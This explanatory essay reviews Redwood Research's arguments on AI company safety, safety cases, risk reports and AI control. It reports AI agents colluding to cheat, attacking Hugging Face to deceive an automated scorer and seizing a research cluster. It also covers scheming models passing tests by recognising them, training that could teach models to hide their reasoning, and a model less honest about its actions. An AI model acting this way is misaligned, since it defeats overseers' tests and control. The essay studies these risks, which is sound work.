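Shlegeris thinks it is quite plausible that a company with a clear lead would be as irresponsible as the one he describes. If many companies deploy powerful AI at about the same time, he thinks it is very likely that at least some of them will be that irresponsible.

When several companies are equally advanced, he wants the ten to work on their own company's safety first. A made-up example shows why the careless company deserves so much attention. Suppose two careful companies each have a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival has a 30% risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 37%. Halving the risk at the careless company would lower this to about 23%, compared with about 33% from halving it at both careful companies.

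When one careless company is clearly ahead, the companies behind it may do more good with exportable research, meaning safety research the leader can adopt. The leader will probably have dangerous systems first, and precautions at the other companies won't contain them.

This advice assumes that a company knows whether it is behind. One commenter pointed out that companies keep some capabilities secret, so a company can't easily be sure that another is far ahead. A company that wrongly thought it was behind might neglect its own safeguards just as its systems became dangerous. The commenter also doubted that any company would yield to a leader it considered irresponsible. They suggested that companies look for ways to prove a lead without revealing how they achieved it. Companies could then make enforceable promises to yield if a rival proved that it was far enough ahead.

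Outsiders make up most of the workforce in either case. Transformer cites an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI released its first GPT model, and about six times as many by 2025. Even a small fraction of them would outnumber the ten insiders. But any technique they offer a company has to pass the same two tests, and it has to work on models and internal software that they may never have seen. Shlegeris therefore wants researchers to start now on techniques that are feasible on a low budget. One reader had more hope for weaker, cheaper techniques than for more ambitious ones, because a safety technique helps only if a company deploys it in time.

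Outsiders can also investigate things that the company's own staff would struggle to investigate or publish. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI voluntarily gave three outsiders access to information about what its agents had done. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) identifies them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, then at Redwood. They worked for six days and produced a 91-page report. In a summary for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack.

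The investigators also found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could deceive it. Journalists had widely assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* explains that they already had a way to get the answers. Cotra concluded that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. A finding like that could greatly help ten employees persuade sceptical managers, particularly since it came from people outside the company.

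But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. Their work covered 7 to 13 July, leaving out most of the following week, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the incident. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have caught one. In October, METR and Redwood reported on a separate pilot review, which had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told both organisations it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, and that neither had verified the fixes.

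## Why Redwood doubts safety cases and company safety frameworks

METR and Redwood had to take OpenAI's word that it had fixed the weaknesses they found. Many safety researchers want companies to provide a safety case that outsiders can check. Companies have moved some way towards this by publishing safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tie safeguards to what their models can do. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubt that the frameworks will lead to convincing safety cases for the most dangerous systems, at least if those systems arrive soon.

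### Greenblatt's forecast

In January 2025, Greenblatt estimated a less than 20% chance that AI companies would succeed in making high-assurance safety cases if they built and used TEDAI within four years. TEDAI is his abbreviation for AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. A high-assurance safety case would have to convince an outside auditor that the company was very unlikely ever to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. He suggested limiting that risk to 0.25% over the company's lifetime, though he had some sympathy for 1%. Ideally, the entire industry would share that limit, so a company that made up a quarter of the industry would be allowed about 0.06%.

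Anyone who steals a model can run it without its developer's safeguards, so the safety case would have to cover theft. Greenblatt thinks this very likely requires the highest security level on the think tank RAND's scale, which means withstanding the top-priority hacking operations of the world's most capable states. He doubts that any company could reach that level in four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.

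The company would also have to show that its model was not scheming, or that a scheming model could do no serious harm. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance that the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models would all be reassuring. Even then, he would put the chance of scheming at about 3%. To reach 0.25%, the company would need another argument that lowered that estimate by a factor of 12 or 13.

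AI control might provide it, but Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that control can't deliver even a tenfold reduction without making the company uncompetitive. If the two estimates are independent, the chance of getting both the reassuring evidence and the tenfold reduction is 0.15 × 0.60, or 9%. Even then, the remaining risk would be 0.3%, slightly over the limit.

Greenblatt considers several possible solutions. Researchers might learn to translate a model's inner workings into something people can read, but he thinks a full translation is very unlikely so soon. Simpler methods of looking inside models might work, but nobody has a confirmed schemer to test them on. Earlier AI systems could also speed up the research. On optimistic assumptions, he estimates that they would add about six years' worth of work, but five of those years come from AIs that make research ten times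 faster, and the company would need a safety case for those AIs too.

A company that couldn't make a safety case could pause until it could. Greenblatt doesn't expect any company to do this alone, because the pause would probably last many years and leave it unable to compete. He also thinks a company notably more responsible than its rivals usually shouldn't pause, since it could use its more powerful AI to reduce the risk from other companies' AI. He expects less responsible companies to find this reasoning just as persuasive. He thinks companies would probably continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe every year, though some might stop if their leaders thought the risk was above 50%.

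He concludes that a test is worth little if a good result would go into a safety case but a bad result wouldn't change what anyone does. He would rather safety researchers produce evidence of danger that outsiders can understand, or find out which safety techniques work best. He also told people who supported Anthropic because they expected it to pause that they should reconsider that reason, although he still thought the company was good on balance.

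Part of this pessimism comes from how strict the limit is. Greenblatt thinks a case for 5% risk is more feasible, though it would probably still need the highest level of security. Someone who starts out thinking that scheming is very unlikely would need much less evidence to rule it out.

### Safety cases and adversaries

Shlegeris thinks aviation and nuclear power, where engineers already use safety cases, are poor analogies for AI, though advocates of safety cases often cite them. An aircraft has an enormous number of parts, but engineers understand them and can measure how often they fail, and no part is trying to defeat the safety case. An AI system may consist of one model that nobody understands, surrounded by fairly simple software, and the model or a person misusing it may look for gaps in the safety case. Test results are also weaker evidence for AI, because a scheming model may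 pass tests only because it recognises them as tests, whereas a valve that has passed a thousand tests will probably pass the next one.

One reader replied that this describes what researchers don't yet know, and that alignment research exists to find out how to build AI systems that don't become adversaries. Shlegeris conceded that he had taken the adversarial view for granted and should have allowed for safety cases that don't depend on it. Another participant thought developers could probably combine control with other evidence to argue that the risk was 1–5%, even with very powerful, opaque models, but called that risk horrifying.

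Redwood has helped adapt safety cases to AI. *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, a summary of Redwood's work, describes a safety case sketch that Redwood wrote with the UK's AI Security Institute. The sketch sets out how a developer could argue that its models are incapable of subverting the measures that control them. Shlegeris's objection therefore doesn't rule out safety cases for AI, but it does mean that their record in aviation is weak evidence of how well they would work against a scheming model.

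Another commenter pointed out that a safety case might contain a mistake, which is a problem even without an adversary. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated that the explosion was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, and the commenter's impression was that most of the remaining risk came from a possible error in the calculation. If a safety case for AI has even a 2% chance of a serious error, it can't by itself establish that the risk is below 0.25%.

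Supporters of safety cases also argue that requiring companies to show their systems are safe before going ahead would give them a reason to pay for the missing research and less reason to race. One commenter suggested introducing the requirement early, while models are harmless enough to pass easily, so that it would already be normal by the time a company wanted to release a model it couldn't show was safe. Someone else doubted that governments could coordinate well enough to make companies wait. Richard Ngo worried that regulators with wide discretion over what counts as an adequate case would be easy to pressure into approving one in the national interest. He thought a law listing specific duties would be more resistant to such pressure.

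The argument about incentives is strong where a regulator can stop a company. Greenblatt's forecast is mostly about companies that nobody can stop, and a careless company could meet its own duty with a weak safety case.

### Reporting the risk instead

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, from September 2025, proposes that companies publish the evidence about the risk they pose, whether or not it is reassuring. A risk report would cover security breaches, cases of misaligned behaviour, broken commitments and interviews with employees about what worries them. It would also list the dangers the company lacks the evidence to rule out. It wouldn't need to give an overall estimate of the risk, as long as readers had enough information to make their own.

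Redwood's main reason for doubting safety cases is their effect on the people who write them. Researchers whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reassuring evidence, particularly if the company plans to go ahead anyway and wants to look good. Researchers writing a risk report would face similar pressure, but they would at least be told to give the strongest arguments on both sides.

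Critics could reply that this lets companies off too lightly. Evidence about powerful AI will be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. Concluding publicly that nobody has found compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to continue, whereas concluding that a company can't show its model is safe sounds like a reason to pause. Redwood agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, and suggests that they might include a safety case in the report for others to criticise. But it expects a focus on safety cases to produce bad ones, and doubts that pointing out their flaws would move anyone to strong action. This prediction about politics doesn't answer the moral complaint that companies are being let off too lightly.

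Redwood wants independent experts to review each report, along with anything the company removes before publication, and to say publicly whether the removals hide evidence of risk. Ideally, outsiders with the same access as employees would write the report too. Redwood has some sympathy for waiting to require the full version until AI speeds up progress in algorithms by about 50% or could do an entry-level technical job, but it wants companies to start practising now.

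Companies usually publish safety information when they release a model. In *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides* (August 2025), Greenblatt argues against tying new requirements to releases. Companies are already rushing to release, so safety staff would rush the extra work and do it badly. He also thinks most of the risk probably comes from models companies use internally, and a company could run a far more capable model in-house for months without releasing it. He would prefer quarterly reports, with a special rule for internal models much more capable than the public ones.

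A quarterly report may appear after a dangerous model is already in use. Greenblatt accepts this as long as progress is gradual and companies' safeguards are already strong enough for any model they might plausibly train in the next six months. No company could maintain that margin if AI systems greatly accelerated AI research. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reach a similar position on regulation. They would regulate companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research or computing, and would often focus on those companies' procedures instead of individual models.

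### Accidental training on written reasoning

In 2026, Redwood's criticism of companies has focused on whether their evidence is reliable. A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), can reveal an intention to misbehave, but only if training hasn't taught the model to make the reasoning look good. If the automated graders that score a model's work are also given its reasoning, they may lower the score for worrying thoughts, and the model may learn to stop writing them down.

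Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought (CoT) in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood thinks Anthropic would probably have caught it by inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders saw. If an error affects 8% of episodes, the chance that 100 random samples all miss it is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 0.02%. A separate error in training Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it.

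Redwood thanked Anthropic for disclosing the errors and noted that the company did not rely much on written reasoning to assess risk. Redwood was more worried about similar carelessness later, when AI systems do much of the development and the company depends on its measurements to decide whether to stop.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping graders away from its models' reasoning. OpenAI later built a system to detect such errors, scanned its past training and found that it had made the same mistake. It showed Redwood a draft of its findings. According to Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' reasoning remained about as informative on a standard measure. The reviewer thought this evidence removed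 about 80% of the extra concern.

The rest is harder to remove. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of the affected episodes, and the graders marked it down only when it did. It could learn to leave out those remarks without changing either of OpenAI's measurements. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something this worrying. Even very weak pressure might matter if the training was long enough, but OpenAI treats the amount of training as a commercial secret. A high-assurance safety case would have to convince readers who suspect the company of selecting its evidence, and the reviewer found OpenAI's account not at all convincing for them, though very reasonable for readers who trust the company.

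Redwood noticed that Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 4 seemed to mention training on the model's reasoning, but Redwood couldn't tell whether Google does this intentionally.

### The forecast so far

TEDAI does not exist yet, so Greenblatt's forecast can't be settled yet. The closest thing to a trial run was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR reviewed the report and agreed with its risk estimate, but doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

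The pilot has almost no bearing on the forecast. The team chose the name "risk report" because they were not claiming to have met a level of risk set in advance. They were also reassured that Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected, and a company could not expect TEDAI to be limited in this way. The pilot does show that Redwood's alternative is workable, though slow. The report appeared in late October but described the risks as of that summer, with only limited discussion of newer models.

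Anthropic has continued to publish such reports, and METR has been less satisfied with at least one of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. METR thought a survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. This modestly supports Greenblatt's view, since an auditor was already unconvinced by a report on models far weaker than TEDAI.

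The August 2026 report openly disclosed failures. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists them, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. A company writing a safety case would have had less reason to disclose either.

Anthropic's changes to its framework are stronger evidence for Redwood's doubts. In May 2025, Anthropic removed a requirement to withstand theft by employees with any access to the systems that process its models. About a week later, it announced that it had met the security standard it had just weakened. Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, objected that a company shouldn't quietly weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the framework and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.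 It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Greenblatt had predicted a similar change and given the same reason for it.

Anthropic's new policy relies heavily on risk reports, as Redwood had recommended. But it gives up the promise to stop, which is the trade that critics of risk reports feared.

OpenAI, by contrast, has moved towards safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models practise tasks and graders score the results. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult.

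Bu Shuqing (2026) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. After a team writes its safety case, a colleague looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. The dissenting report directly addresses Redwood's worry about researchers who only look for reassurance. The technical guidelines also borrow from work on adversaries, for example by having developers attack their own test environments with models taken from the training run. The guidelines would also stop automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

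OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and that its requirements were slowing its releases. This is the best evidence so far against Redwood's pessimism, because OpenAI is accepting delays while it has close competitors. OpenAI also estimates that its expanded monitoring adds a substantial 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

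But OpenAI has not set a limit anything like 0.25%, and its September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. Its own senior managers hold the veto. Its summer pause in training lasted two weeks, whereas Greenblatt was writing about a pause of many years and had conceded that companies would accept short delays. He had also expected some to hold back if they caught a model seriously misbehaving. The cancellation of Astra 6.1 is a mild example. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. OpenAI still hopes to build future models on the same base.

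One of Greenblatt's premises is now out of date. He wrote in January 2025 that essentially no AI company showed much public interest in coordinating with others, but Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. If its standards required all three to wait for a convincing safety case, each would lose less by waiting, though a company outside the group could still go ahead.
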